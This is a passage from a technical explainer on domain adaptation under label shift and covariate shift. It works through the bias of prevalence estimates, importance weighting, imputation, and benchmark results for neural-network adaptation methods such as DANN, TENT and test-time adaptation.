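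The check also works on a summary of the inputs, such as a model's predictions. If label shift holds for the full inputs, it also holds for any summary of them, so a contradiction in the summary rules it out for both. In the earlier mammography counts from Duke and Emory, label shift implied an impossible share of malignant cases for the main model, although sampling error alone can sometimes produce such values. The shares implied for the two comparison models were far too high but still possible, so they passed the check.

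No comparable check exists for covariate shift, because it allows the target to have any mix of inputs. Unlabelled inputs may show that the source has too few examples of some kind to estimate P(Y | X) for those inputs, but they cannot show that P(Y | X) has changed. Rejecting label shift is therefore not evidence for covariate shift, since both assumptions may be false.

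## How much error a false assumption adds

Unlabelled inputs often fit several assumptions equally well, so an engineer may well apply a correction whose assumption is false. This does not necessarily make the correction harmful. The change in target risk has three parts:

R_T(corrected) − R_T(unadapted) = −(error removed) + (error from the false assumption) + (estimation error)

The error removed is how much target risk would fall if the correction achieved its goal, such as adjusting the model to the true class proportions. The error from the false assumption is how much higher the risk would be if the correction were instead made under that assumption, even with unlimited data. Estimation error is the further risk added by having only finite data. The correction helps if the error removed is greater than the sum of the other two.

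### A false-positive rate that rises

In an earlier example, a model flagged 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and inverting the confusion matrix gave the correct prevalence of 10%. The inversion relies on the model having the same error rates within each class in both populations, a condition that Lipton and colleagues derive from label shift.

Suppose that a new scanner breaks this assumption, and the model now flags 20% of healthy target patients. It still flags 90% of the ill, and the true prevalence is still 10%. Out of 1,000 patients, the model flags 90 who are ill and 180 who are healthy, or 27%. The engineer doesn't know about the change and solves the equation with the source rates:

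0.90π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.27

The solution is 21.25%, more than twice the true prevalence.

To get the error in general, let π be the true prevalence, t the true-positive rate, f the source's false-positive rate and f′ the target's. The model flags a share πt + (1 − π)f′ of the target. The engineer subtracts f from this share and divides by t − f, so the estimate exceeds π by

(1 − π) · (f′ − f) / (t − f)

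In the example this is 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.80, or 11.25 percentage points. If the true-positive rate also changes, that adds a similar term with π in place of 1 − π. At a prevalence of 10%, a change in the false-positive rate affects the estimate nine times as much as an equal change in the true-positive rate, because there are nine healthy patients for every ill one.

A small gap between the rates magnifies this bias, as it does sampling error. If the source rates had been 55% and 45%, the same 10-point rise in the false-positive rate would have added 90 points to the estimate, and the engineer would have concluded that everyone was ill. A higher false-positive rate also helps explain the impossible malignant share in the earlier mammography example.

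A larger target sample does not reduce the bias. With 1,000 patients, the estimate of 21.25% has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the engineer treats the source rates as exact. With 100,000 patients, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, but the estimate is still 11.25 points too high. With 1,000 patients, a rise of only about 1.4 points in the false-positive rate makes the bias as large as the standard error.

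### The same wrong estimate can help or harm

The source prevalence, which the unadapted model implicitly uses, determines whether an estimate of 21.25% is good enough. If the source prevalence was also 10%, the class proportions have not changed and no correction was needed. Adjusting to 21.25% anyway multiplies every patient's odds of illness by 2.43. This raises a score of 0.30 to 0.51, so a 50% cut-off now classifies that patient as ill.

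If half the source patients were ill, the adjustment moves the assumed prevalence from 50% to 21.25%, which is still wrong but much closer to the true 10%. If the unadapted model gives a patient an 80% probability of illness, the adjustment lowers it to 52%. Using the true prevalence would have lowered it to 31%.

The table gives the squared error of the predicted probabilities in the target, for a calibrated model with only two outputs, flagged and not flagged.

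| Prevalence in the source | Squared error, unadapted model | Squared error, corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.077 | 0.108 |
| 20% | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| 30% | 0.128 | 0.108 |
| 50% | 0.162 | 0.108 |

The last column is constant because the adjustment replaces any source prevalence in the predictions with 21.25%. The correction lowers the error only if the source prevalence was above 21.25%.

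In the last row, adjusting to the true prevalence would have reduced the error by 0.085, from 0.162 to 0.077. The false assumption adds back 0.031. It adds the same amount in the first row, where there was nothing for the correction to remove.

Most of the added error comes from estimating the prevalence, not from the adjustment itself. If a disease registry supplied the true prevalence of 10%, the corrected model would have an error of 0.077 for any source prevalence. The best possible predictions, which account for the new false-positive rate, have an error of 0.070. So a false assumption of label shift can add little error, provided the engineer doesn't need it to estimate the class proportions.

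The correction can also move individual predictions in the wrong direction. When false alarms become more common, a flag is weaker evidence of illness. If the source prevalence was 10%, a flagged patient's probability of illness is 50% in the source and 33% in the target. The correction instead raises it from 50% to 71%, because it assumes that higher prevalence caused the extra flags.

### A label that changes where the target inputs lie

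Covariate-shift weighting can fail in the same way, although it helped in the earlier two-point example. In that example, 20% of source inputs and 80% of target inputs are at x = 2. Weighting moved the slope from 1.50 to 1.94 and cut the target error from 0.85 to 0.19.

Now suppose that the label at x = 2 is 4 in the source but only 2 in the target. A line with a slope of 1 would fit the target perfectly, so weighting has moved the slope away from the right answer. The weighted fit's target error is 3.01, compared with 0.85 for the unweighted fit. (The unweighted line predicts 3 at x = 2, which happens to be equally far from 4 and from 2, so its error has not changed.)

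The unweighted fit is better here only because it fits the source relation poorly. A flexible model that fitted both source points exactly would predict 4 at x = 2 and have a target error of 3.2, with or without weights. Weighting makes the line fit the source relation more closely near the target inputs, which is a disadvantage when that relation no longer holds.

Weighting stops helping well before the label reaches 2. Target error depends on the squared distance between the fitted slope and the best slope for the target, so the weighted fit is better as long as the best slope is closer to 1.94 than to 1.50. If the label at x = 2 is c, the best slope is

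(0.2 + 1.6c) / 3.4

This equals the midpoint, 1.72, when c is about 3.53. A 12% fall in the label therefore cancels the benefit of weights that are correct for the inputs. Half-strength weights, which give a slope of 1.80, help until the label falls below about 3.38. With a label of 2, their error is 2.18, less than with full weights but far more than with none.

The location of the change matters even more than its size. The label at x = 1 would have to fall from 1 to −2.75 before weighting did harm, because only a fifth of the target inputs are there and they have less influence on the slope. The amplification of misspecification described earlier also comes from errors that are rare in the source and common in the target.

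The direction in which a label changes also matters. If the label at x = 2 rises from 4 to 5, the covariate shift assumption is just as false as if the label had fallen to 3. But the weighted fit now has an error of 1.18 and the unweighted fit 3.25. Both errors are larger than before, and the advantage of weighting has grown from 0.66 to 2.07.

### When label shift is only approximately true

Each example so far covers one particular violation. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* provides a more general guarantee for the maximum-likelihood estimate of the class proportions, which EM computes. The guarantee holds when a share κ of the target inputs comes from any other distribution and label shift holds for the rest.

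The rise in the false-positive rate fits this description because it has the same effect on the flags as replacing 10% of the target inputs, all from healthy patients, with inputs that the model always flags. Maximum likelihood then gives the same 21.25% estimate as inversion, because a model with two outputs can match the 27% flag rate exactly. Among the uncontaminated inputs, 11.1% of patients are ill, so the estimate is 10.1 percentage points too high for that group.

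Let β list the class proportions among the uncontaminated inputs, let β̂ be the estimate, and let ‖β̂ − β‖ be the sum of the absolute differences between them. For k classes and n target inputs, and with the source class distributions known exactly, the paper proves that

C · ‖β̂ − β‖² ≤ κ + [k · log(n/k) + ξ] / n

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ). The constant C is larger when the classes are easier to tell apart. It depends on the smallest difference between any mixture of some of the classes and any mixture of the others. If one class looks exactly like a mixture of others, C is zero and the bound gives no protection, since the data cannot determine the proportions even without contamination.

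The proof starts from a robust estimator. Maximum likelihood compares two candidate sets of proportions by adding up the logarithms of their likelihood ratios over the target inputs, and a single strange input can make one of these logarithms enormous. The robust estimator replaces the logarithm with a function that always lies between −1 and 1, so no single input can dominate the comparison. The paper then shows that, in this problem, the maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies the definition of the robust one, so the robust estimator's guarantee applies to it too. An earlier guarantee from 2023 covered only a specific type of contamination.

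The two terms on the right correspond to the last two parts of the accounting. The second is estimation error, which shrinks as the target sample grows, while κ does not. According to the paper, contamination makes little difference when κ is small compared with k · log(n/k) / n. For two classes, that quantity is about 1.2% with 1,000 target inputs and 0.02% with 100,000. A contamination of 0.5% might go unnoticed in the smaller sample but be the main source of error in the larger one.

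The bound limits the squared error, so it allows the error to grow with the square root of κ. If contamination is a quarter as common, the maximum error the bound allows only halves. The actual effect can be smaller. With inputs that the model always flags, the error is proportional to κ. If the 10% were inputs that the model never flags, the estimate would be 8.75%, only 2.4 points from the truth.

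The guarantee describes how the error scales, but it is far too loose for an engineer to use in judging whether a particular correction is safe. With the constants in the proof and a classifier whose rates are 90% and 10%, the bound rules out no prevalence unless the target has more than 500 million inputs and the contamination is below about 0.1%.

The paper also covers classifier errors, which matter because, as Garg and colleagues point out, EM always has to use estimated probabilities. The new bound replaces κ with the average error of the predicted probabilities multiplied by the largest ratio of target to source class proportions, and adds a term if the predictions don't average to the assumed source proportions. The same classifier error can therefore do more damage if some class has become much more common. If the full set of predicted probabilities is calibrated, these terms disappear,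 although C may be smaller than it would be with exact probabilities.

The paper presents its results as support for Saerens and colleagues' 2002 finding that EM was more robust than inverting the confusion matrix. The results show that EM degrades gradually, but the paper proves no corresponding limit on how well inversion can do, and in the two-output example both methods give the same wrong answer.

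### Filling in missing values

Most experiments on these corrections vary the size of the shift and keep the assumption true. The label-shift experiment in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, for example, combined 11 training prevalences with 11 test prevalences and drew 60,500 test samples of product reviews for each method. Research on missing data includes a test in which the assumption gradually becomes less true.

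Imputation fills in the missing entries of a dataset with predictions. The model learns from rows where a value is recorded and predicts it in rows where it is missing, so the recorded rows are the source and the others are the target. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (Shannon, Liu and Reluga, 2026) shows that this is covariate shift if the chance that a value is missing depends only on the row's recorded values, a condition statisticians call "missing at random". For example, if people with a degree often leave out their income, the condition holds as long as graduates with high and low incomes leave it out equally often.

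Their method first fills each gap with a rough guess, usually the column's average, and then goes through the incomplete columns in turn:

1. Estimate importance weights for the recorded rows with a classifier that predicts from the other columns whether this column's value is recorded.
2. Cap and flatten the weights.
3. Fit the prediction model with these weights, and replace the earlier guesses in the column.

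The cycle repeats until the filled-in values stabilize. Compared with the same procedure without weights, weighting reduced the root-mean-square error by 3% on average and the distance between the distributions of imputed and true values by 7%. These gains are modest, and they come from simulations in which the values were missing at random.

Shannon and colleagues also varied how strongly the missingness depended on the visible columns. When it did not depend on them, there was no shift to correct, and weighting brought no improvement. The advantage of weighting grew as the dependence became stronger.

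They then violated the assumptions in two tests. In one, they made the weight model increasingly wrong. In the other, they made missingness depend on variables they had removed from the data, so the values were no longer missing at random. The ratio of weighted to unweighted error rose gradually as the violations grew, and weighting still gave lower error than no weighting when the weights were mildly to moderately wrong. Shannon and colleagues acknowledge, however, that weighting can produce more error than leaving the rows unweighted.

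The two-point example suggests why moderately wrong weights can still be useful. If the labels are the same in both populations, the line improves as long as the engineer gives x = 2 more weight than it has in the source, even if the amount is wrong. The true share of target inputs at x = 2 is 80%. Assuming 50% gives an error of 0.26 and assuming 100% gives 0.20, compared with 0.85 for the unweighted fit. Weights do harm only when they go in the wrong direction, such as assuming 10%, which raises the error to 1.55. In the imputation method, capping and flattening also limit how far a bad weight model can move the fit.

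If missingness depends on unseen values, even perfect weights would not solve the problem. Suppose a survey covers 100 people without a degree, who all earn 30,000, and 100 graduates, half of whom earn 40,000 and half 80,000. Twenty of the non-graduates and 40 of the graduates leave out their income. An engineer fills every gap with a single average, either unweighted or weighted to match the mix of graduates and non-graduates among the people who left it out.

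| Graduates who leave out their income | True average of the missing incomes | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 high earners and 10 low earners | 56,700 | 40,000 | 45,600 |
| 10 high earners and 30 low earners | 43,300 | 45,700 | 54,400 |

The assumption is equally false in both rows, and the weights are the same. In the first row, weighting corrects for the number of missing graduates but not for the fact that most of them are high earners, and the estimate still gets closer to the truth. In the second, the unweighted estimate has two errors that nearly cancel: it includes too few graduates, but those it includes earn more on average than graduates overall. Weighting removes only the first error, so it makes the estimate worse.

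Shannon and colleagues also prove a limit on how much weighting can change. If values are missing at random, the average squared difference between the weighted and unweighted fits in the target, with unlimited data, is at most

(ε_T + √B · ε_S)²

Here ε_S and ε_T are the root-mean-square errors of the model family's best approximations to the true relation in the source and target, and B is the largest importance weight. For a correct model both errors are zero, and weighting changes nothing. This agrees with their finding that linear models gained more from weighting than random forests or neural networks did. Small errors in the weights also matter little for a flexible model with plenty of data, because even the right weights would hardly change it.

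### Why a small shift leaves less room for error

In the label-shift example, the false assumption adds 11.25 points to the estimated prevalence regardless of how much the prevalence really changed, so it does the most damage when there was no change. When the prevalence falls 40 points, from 50% to 10%, the correction still removes nearly three quarters of the error.

A smaller error can also make importance weighting harmful when the shift is small, but the amount of harm follows a different pattern. The table shows the two-point example with different shares of target inputs at x = 2, while the source share stays at 20%. The last two columns show how much weighting changes the target error when the target label at x = 2 is 3.7 or 2 instead of 4. A positive number means weighting increased the error.

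| Target inputs at x = 2 | Label below which weighting does harm | Change in error, label 3.7 | Change in error, label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.79 | +0.014 | +0.283 |
| 50% | 3.63 | −0.045 | +0.975 |
| 80% | 3.53 | −0.238 | +2.162 |

With a label of 3.7, weighting does harm only when the input shift is smallest, but with a label of 2, it does harm in every row, and the harm is greatest when the input shift is largest. A large input shift gives weights far from 1, which pull the fit strongly towards the outdated label. When the shift is small, the weights are close to 1 and can do little damage even if the assumption behind them is badly wrong. The label-shift correction can do more damage when the true shift is small, because a change in the false-positive rate can make it estimate a large shift where none exists.

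With estimation error, an even smaller violation of the assumption can make weighting harmful. With 100 source examples and 80% of target inputs at x = 2, weighting starts to do harm when the noise has a standard deviation of about 6. Changing the target label at x = 2 from 4 to 3.7 lowers that threshold to about 4. If the standard deviation is 5, neither the noise nor the false assumption would make weighting harmful alone, but together they do.

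## How neural-network adaptation compares with the unadapted model

Most corrections designed for neural networks change the network itself instead of reweighting examples or outputs. Some make its internal features similar on source and target inputs, and others make its predictions on the target more confident or consistent. Few come with a guarantee, so the main evidence for them is their accuracy on benchmarks. For years, the class proportions in those benchmarks hardly differed between source and target. When researchers made the proportions differ, many adapted networks did worse than the unadapted one.

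### Aligning source and target features

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, a classifier predicts the label from those numbers, and a discriminator predicts whether the image came from the source or the target. The extractor and the classifier minimize

source classification loss − λ · discriminator loss

while the discriminator tries to lower its own loss. The extractor therefore learns features that classify the source well but do not reveal an image's origin. A variant called CDANN also gives the discriminator the predicted class probabilities.

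This is the marginal alignment described earlier, which can go wrong when class proportions differ. If it succeeds completely, the classifier flags the same share of patients in both populations. Suppose half the source patients are ill but only 10% of the target patients are. If the classifier flags half of each population, it can be perfect on the source, but it must be wrong about at least 40% of the target. Flagging a smaller share only moves errors from the target to the source, and the two error rates still add up to at least 40%. Training keeps the source error low, so most of the errors fall on the target. If illness is rarer in the target but looks the same on film, a classifier that is perfect on the source stays perfect on the target without alignment.

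Zhao and colleagues proved a general version in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019). For two classes,

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (d_Y − d_Z)²

where d_Y is the distance between the class proportions of the two populations and d_Z is the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 to 1, and the bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. The proof has three steps:

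1. In each population, the distance between true and predicted class proportions is at most the square root of the error.
2. The classifier uses only the features, so its predictions on the two populations can differ by at most d_Z.
3. By the triangle inequality, d_Y is at most √(source error) + d_Z + √(target error), and rearranging gives the bound.

Better alignment lowers d_Z, which raises the lower bound on error. In the example, perfect alignment gives a bound of only 7%, far below the 40% from counting flags, so the bound can be quite loose. It applies to the sum of the two errors, so it does not prove that every alignment harms the target.

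### Training on the model's own labels

Self-training uses the network's predictions on target inputs as labels. The simplest version, PseudoLabel, uses only predictions above a confidence threshold and gradually increases their influence during training. FixMatch takes the label from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the network to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student labels the target images, trains a new network from scratch on them and the source data, and repeats the process with the new network's labels.

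When class proportions change, some of these labels become much less reliable. The earlier model flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If half the patients are ill, 90% of its "ill" labels are correct. If only 10% are ill, it flags as many healthy patients as ill ones, so half of its "ill" labels are wrong. The overall share of wrong labels is 10% in both cases, so it does not reveal the problem. Discarding low-confidence labels does not fix this, because the model's confidence still reflects the source prevalence.

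### Recomputing normalization statistics

Batch normalization subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A trained network normally uses statistics from its training data. The BN-adapt method replaces them with statistics from the target data, which requires no labels or further training.

This works well if a new scanner shifts every measurement, but a change in prevalence also moves the mean. In an invented example, a feature is centred on 0 for healthy patients and 4 for ill ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Half the source patients are ill, so the mean is 2, and the classifier flags everyone above the mean. The table shows the target error.

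| What changed | Unadapted model | Recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| A new scanner subtracts 1.6 from every value | 17.2% | 2.3% |
| Illness falls from 50% to 10% | 2.3% | 31.0% |
| A new scanner adds 3 and illness falls to 10% | 75.7% | 31.0% |

In the second row, the mean falls to 0.4 because there are fewer ill patients. The cut-off falls with it, so the classifier flags about a third of the healthy patients. The correction has the same fault in the last row, but it still helps because the unadapted model does worse there.

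### Minimizing prediction entropy

The entropy of a prediction is

−Σ p(y) · log p(y)

which is zero when the network is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. TENT, a widely used method, first recomputes the normalization statistics and then adjusts the scale and offset of each normalized feature to lower the average entropy on target inputs. The idea is that confident predictions tend to be correct. But a network that assigns every input to the same class with certainty also has zero entropy.

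Suppose a model gives 90 patients a 20% probability of illness and the other 10 an 80% probability. Training lowers the average entropy of these predictions, but it can only multiply everyone's odds of illness by the same number. Dividing the odds by 16 lowers the average entropy from 0.72 bits to 0.18 bits, but the model then classifies everyone as healthy. Training moves the odds down because the group of 90 affects the average more than the group of 10. If the groups were the same size, their effects would cancel at first and training would have no initial direction.

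Adaptation can also fail in real networks. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks with batch normalization were unstable under adaptation when test batches were small, mixed several kinds of shift or had unbalanced classes. Networks that normalize each image separately were more stable, but entropy minimization sometimes made them assign every image to a single class, especially under severe shifts. Very large parameter updates, which Niu and colleagues trace to unreliable images, often came just before this collapse. Their remedy excludes images with high-entropy predictions and favours parameter values where small changes have less effect.

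### What RLSbench found

The largest comparison of these methods under changed class proportions is *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), which tested 13 methods on 14 datasets of images, text and tables and trained more than 30,000 models. The datasets provided 56 pairs of source and target populations whose inputs already differed within each class, for example because the target images came from other hospitals or later years. Garg and colleagues then resampled each target at five levels of change in class proportions, from none to severe, with two random draws per level, giving 560 pairs.

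When the proportions stayed the same or changed little, most methods beat the unadapted model. Under severe changes, all the methods except Noisy Student often did worse than the unadapted model on the image datasets. Text models were less sensitive, although DANN also did worse than the unadapted model on text. The weakness therefore extends beyond feature alignment, where earlier theory had predicted it.

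Three of the methods were designed for settings where both class proportions and inputs change, but they also often did worse than no adaptation when the changes were severe. Two of the three, weighted versions of DANN and CDANN, multiply the training losses by estimated class weights. Garg and colleagues note that such weights can lose their effect in large networks, as Byrd and Lipton had found.

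These comparisons depend on a fair baseline. On CIFAR-100, an unadapted network trained on unaltered photographs was right 66.0% of the time. Adding randomly cropped and recoloured copies to its training data raised this to 76.7%. DANN, which was also trained with such copies, reached 74.8%. Alignment therefore appears to add almost 9 points when the unadapted network is trained without the copies, but it lowers accuracy by about 2 points when both networks are trained with them.

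The choice of when to stop training can also bias the comparison. Garg and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy on held-out source data, because an engineer without target labels has no better criterion. Stopping at the point with the best target accuracy would have changed accuracy by about 2 points on image data and 8 points on tabular data. Some earlier studies used target labels to make such choices, which makes adaptation look better than it would be in practice.

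### Balancing the classes, then reweighting the output

Garg and colleagues also tested a two-step remedy that works with almost any of these methods:

1. Before each pass through the data, sample the source so that every class is equally common, and sample the target so that every predicted class is equally common. Then run the adaptation method on these samples.
2. After training, estimate the target's class proportions and reweight the output probabilities, as in the earlier label-shift correction.

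The first step removes most of the false signal. In the invented normalization example, an engineer would compute the mean from equal numbers of patients whom the model classifies as ill and healthy. Repeating this until the cut-off stops changing lowers the error from 31.0% to 4.4% in each of the last two rows. If only prevalence changed, the 4.4% error is still worse than the unadapted model's 2.3%, because the model misclassifies some of the patients used to compute the mean. The second step is necessary because balanced training produces a classifier suited to equal class proportions, and the target's classes are not equally common.

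The remedy often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when class proportions changed a lot, and it shifted accuracy by less than half a point when they did not change. Reweighting slightly hurt BN-adapt, TENT and Noisy Student when the change was small. The table gives average accuracy over the 11 image datasets and all five levels of change.

| Method | Mechanism | Without the remedy | With both steps |
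|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | None | 68.9% | 69.0% (reweighting only) |
| DANN | Feature alignment | 70.9% | 71.8% |
| CDANN | Feature alignment | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| FixMatch | Self-training | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| Noisy Student | Self-training | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| BN-adapt | Normalization statistics | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| TENT | Entropy | 69.7% | 71.1% |

Noisy Student may have held up under severe shifts partly because it had little effect on accuracy. Its average accuracy was within 3 points of the unadapted model's on every image dataset, so its gains and losses were smaller than FixMatch's.

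Averages over datasets hide large differences between them. In one task, networks had to find tumours on tissue slides from hospitals outside the training data. The unadapted network was right 77.0% of the time, DANN 86.7%, and DANN with the remedy 88.8%. On satellite images from later years, the unadapted network scored 69.0%, DANN 60.1%, and DANN with the remedy 54.5%. Most of that further drop came from balancing, the remedy's first step, which alone lowered DANN's score to 56.4%. No adaptation method without the remedy beat the unadapted network on these satellite images.

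On text and tabular data, an engineer can often get most of the benefit of adaptation without changing the network. On hospital records used to predict readmission, the unadapted model scored 57.6%, and DANN, CDANN and PseudoLabel all scored slightly lower. Reweighting the unadapted model's output raised its score to 59.0%, close to the best result, 59.9% from CDANN with both steps. On the text dataset, the reweighted unadapted model did best overall.

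On images, however, reweighting the unadapted model had almost no effect on average, and it lowered accuracy on three datasets where the target images were in a very different style. On VisDA, where the shift is from synthetic to real images, accuracy fell from 53.4% to 52.1%. The estimate of class proportions assumes that the network makes the same errors in both populations, which is unlikely when the images change so much. Adding both steps after CDANN had aligned the features raised accuracy from 72.6% to 75.3%. Luo and Ren's earlier results on VisDA also support handling both changes together.

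### Collapse on long streams

In RLSbench, the adaptation ended before the evaluation. Test-time adaptation instead keeps updating a deployed model from the unlabelled inputs it receives, so mistakes can accumulate. Many methods try to prevent this with two copies of the network. The student learns from each new batch, and the teacher provides the labels. The teacher's parameters are a slow average of the student's:

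new teacher = 0.999 · old teacher + 0.001 · student

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) tested this on streams much longer than usual. The first experiment used two common training signals without the safeguards that complete methods add. Consistency training makes the student's predictions match the teacher's on differently altered copies of an image. Contrastive training brings the features of such copies closer together and pushes the features of different images apart. The streams were ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with artificial damage such as noise, blur and fog, and CCC, a long, non-repeating stream of changing damage.

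| Training signal | Teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unadapted) | None | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Consistency | Slow average | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Consistency | Fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive | Slow average | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive | Fixed | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

After one pass, all four versions comfortably beat the unadapted network, so testing only a short stream would not have revealed the failures that followed. After 20 passes, the consistency version with a slow average was well below the unadapted network. On CCC, both versions with a slow average had collapsed, which Sójka and colleagues define as falling below the unadapted model's accuracy.

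A slow teacher only delays the problem, because averaging gradually replaces its original parameters. They still make up 37% of the average after 1,000 updates, but less than 0.01% after 10,000. The rest then comes from students that learned from earlier, partly wrong labels. A worse teacher gives worse labels, which produce a worse student. A fixed teacher also makes mistakes, but those mistakes do not affect its later labels.

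Sójka and colleagues then tested four complete published methods on five long streams with two batch sizes, or 40 cases in all. The original methods ended at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 cases. With a fixed teacher, this happened in only three, all with the smaller batches.

Fixing the teacher also limits how much the student can improve. On the repeated ImageNet-C stream, CoTTA, one of the four methods, reached 52.8% with its original slow teacher but only 35.4% with a fixed one. The unadapted model scored 18.0%, so the safer version lost about half of the gain. Periodically returning the network to its original parameters is simpler and may work better on average. With the larger batches, a method that does this averaged 53.3% over the five streams, compared with 50.4% for the best fixed-teacher method, 36.4% for the unadapted model and 17.4% for TENT.

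### A correction that the method can reject

A method can also leave the network unchanged and decide separately for each input whether to correct its prediction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Correction Helps*, do this with a running summary of past target inputs, which holds the estimated centre of each class's features and how certain each estimate is. For each new input, the method computes three sets of class probabilities:

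- The source prediction, s, is the unadapted network's output.
- The proposal, q, is based on how far the input's features lie from each estimated centre.
- The evaluator, e, uses the same distances but allows for uncertainty about the centres.

The final prediction is proportional to

s^(1−λ) · q^λ

where λ = 0 keeps the unadapted prediction and λ = 1 adopts the proposal. The method chooses the λ that gives the best expected log score if the evaluator's probabilities are right.

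Suppose there are two classes, ill and healthy, and the network gives a patient an 80% probability of illness while the proposal is 30%. If the evaluator gives 40%, the final prediction is also 40%. If the evaluator gives 20%, the final prediction is 30%, because the method cannot go beyond the proposal. If the evaluator gives 85%, the prediction stays at 80%, because any move towards 30% would lower the expected score.

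The final predictions also determine how much each input contributes to the class summaries, so a rejected proposal does less damage to later proposals. Zhang and colleagues report 61.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with calibration close to that of the unadapted model.

This safeguard is weaker than Kouw and Loog's, which keeps the unadapted model unless a change lowers the loss under every possible labelling. The evaluator and the proposal are computed from the same summaries, so they share any systematic error. If an early change in the stream moves the estimated centre of the "ill" class onto healthy patients, the evaluator may accept bad corrections with high confidence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimated gain is not a lower bound on the true gain.

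### Controls with no change in the images

In one test, adaptation did little damage when there was nothing to correct, which suggests that it is not dangerous in itself. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, applied ten adaptation methods to a vision transformer, an architecture without batch normalization, using 5,000 undamaged ImageNet photographs. The unadapted network scored 84.5%, and the methods changed this by between −0.3 and +0.4 points.

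They then changed only the class proportions, making the most common class up to 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Across seven methods and three levels of imbalance, accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +0.3 points. Most changes were small losses, and no method gained noticeably, although label-shift corrections are designed to exploit this kind of shift.

This result is much milder than the failures in RLSbench. One likely reason is that a vision transformer does not use batch statistics, which class proportions can distort. The network also classified most of the photographs correctly, which makes its predictions a better training signal, and 5,000 images may be too few for errors to accumulate.

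In the same study, methods that passed these controls could still fail badly elsewhere. In the main experiments, half the images in each stream came from classes the network had never learned, and all the images were artificially damaged. The unadapted network correctly classified 49.8% of the images from known classes. EATA, an entropy method that leaves out unreliable images, had changed accuracy by at most 0.14 points in the controls. Here it reached 55.0% when the unknown images showed places but only 17.7% when they showed textures. Yang and colleagues' own method, which corrects the features without updating the network, raised accuracy to about 56% with either kind of unknown image.

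### Whether the size of a shift predicts harm

One safeguard is to adapt only when the inputs have changed a lot. *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (AllGhayth, AlOtaibi and AlSubaie, 2026) tested such a gate on a network that counts people in drone footage. The gate used a shift score, which compared the normalization statistics of incoming frames with those of clean footage, and allowed adaptation only when the score was more than twice its value on clean frames. The table gives the mean absolute error in the number of people. Shift scores are in thousandths, and the threshold was 2.2 on that scale.

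| Condition | Shift score | Did the gate allow adaptation? | Error without adaptation | Error with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.10 | No | 36.9 | 34.6 |
| JPEG compression | 1.35 | No | 87.5 | 44.3 |
| Motion blur | 2.07 | No | 93.4 | 42.2 |
| Sensor noise | 6.55 | Yes | 102.3 | 67.1 |
| Low light | 42.79 | Yes | 81.2 | 46.4 |

The average error was 80.3 without adaptation, 66.3 with the gate and 46.9 with constant adaptation. The gate blocked adaptation for compression and blur, where adapting would have roughly halved the error. The rank correlation between the shift score and the reduction in error from adaptation was only 0.20, and five conditions are too few to distinguish that from zero. AllGhayth and colleagues conclude that the network should always adapt.

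This is good evidence against using the size of the shift to decide whether to adapt, and the normalization example shows why the problem is general. Subtracting 1.6 from every value and reducing the rate of illness from 50% to 10% both lower the feature's mean from 2 to 0.4. A gate that checks only the mean would treat both shifts the same way, but recomputing the statistics removes most of the error in the first case and increases the error by almost 29 points in the second.

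The evidence for constant adaptation is weaker. Adapting lowered the error in all five conditions, so even a perfect gate could not have done better than always adapting. The four shifts were artificial changes in the appearance of the same 750 frames, the kind of shift for which recomputed statistics should work best. A gate would be useful only if adaptation did harm in some conditions, and AllGhayth and colleagues say that a proper test would have to include such conditions.

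In some of their other runs, adaptation increased the error. They repeated each test five times with different random seeds. On clean frames, recomputing the statistics gave an average error of 33.8, slightly better than the unadapted model's 36.9, but one of the five runs had an error of 65.2. A version that combined entropy minimization with a rule about how crowds move had the lowest average error on the four damaged versions of the footage, but on clean frames its average error was 57.1 and its worst run reached 156.1.

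## How labelled target examples can test a correction

A few labels from the target can help distinguish covariate shift from label shift when unlabelled inputs cannot. In the earlier blood-test example, 80% of the patients who test positive are ill under covariate shift, but only 50% are under label shift. An engineer who learns the true condition of 30 of these patients would expect 24 to be ill under covariate shift and 15 under label shift. Labels can also show that a correction helps without showing why.

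### Comparing both models on the same patients

The simplest test runs the unadapted and corrected models on the same labelled target patients and counts the errors of each. Suppose the unadapted model misclassifies 20% of patients and the corrected model 17%. On 5% of patients only the corrected model is right, on 2% only the unadapted model is, and on the other 93% they agree. Write b for the 5% and c for the 2%. With n labelled patients, the difference in error rates has a standard error of

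√( [b + c − (b − c)²] / n )

For 300 patients, this standard error is 1.5 percentage points. If the engineer had tested each model on a separate group of 150, the standard error would be 4.5 points, too large to detect a difference of 3 points. Matching the precision of the paired comparison with separate groups would take almost nine times as many labels. Pairing needs fewer labels because each one is used to test both models, and because patients who are hard for both models don't add noise to the difference.

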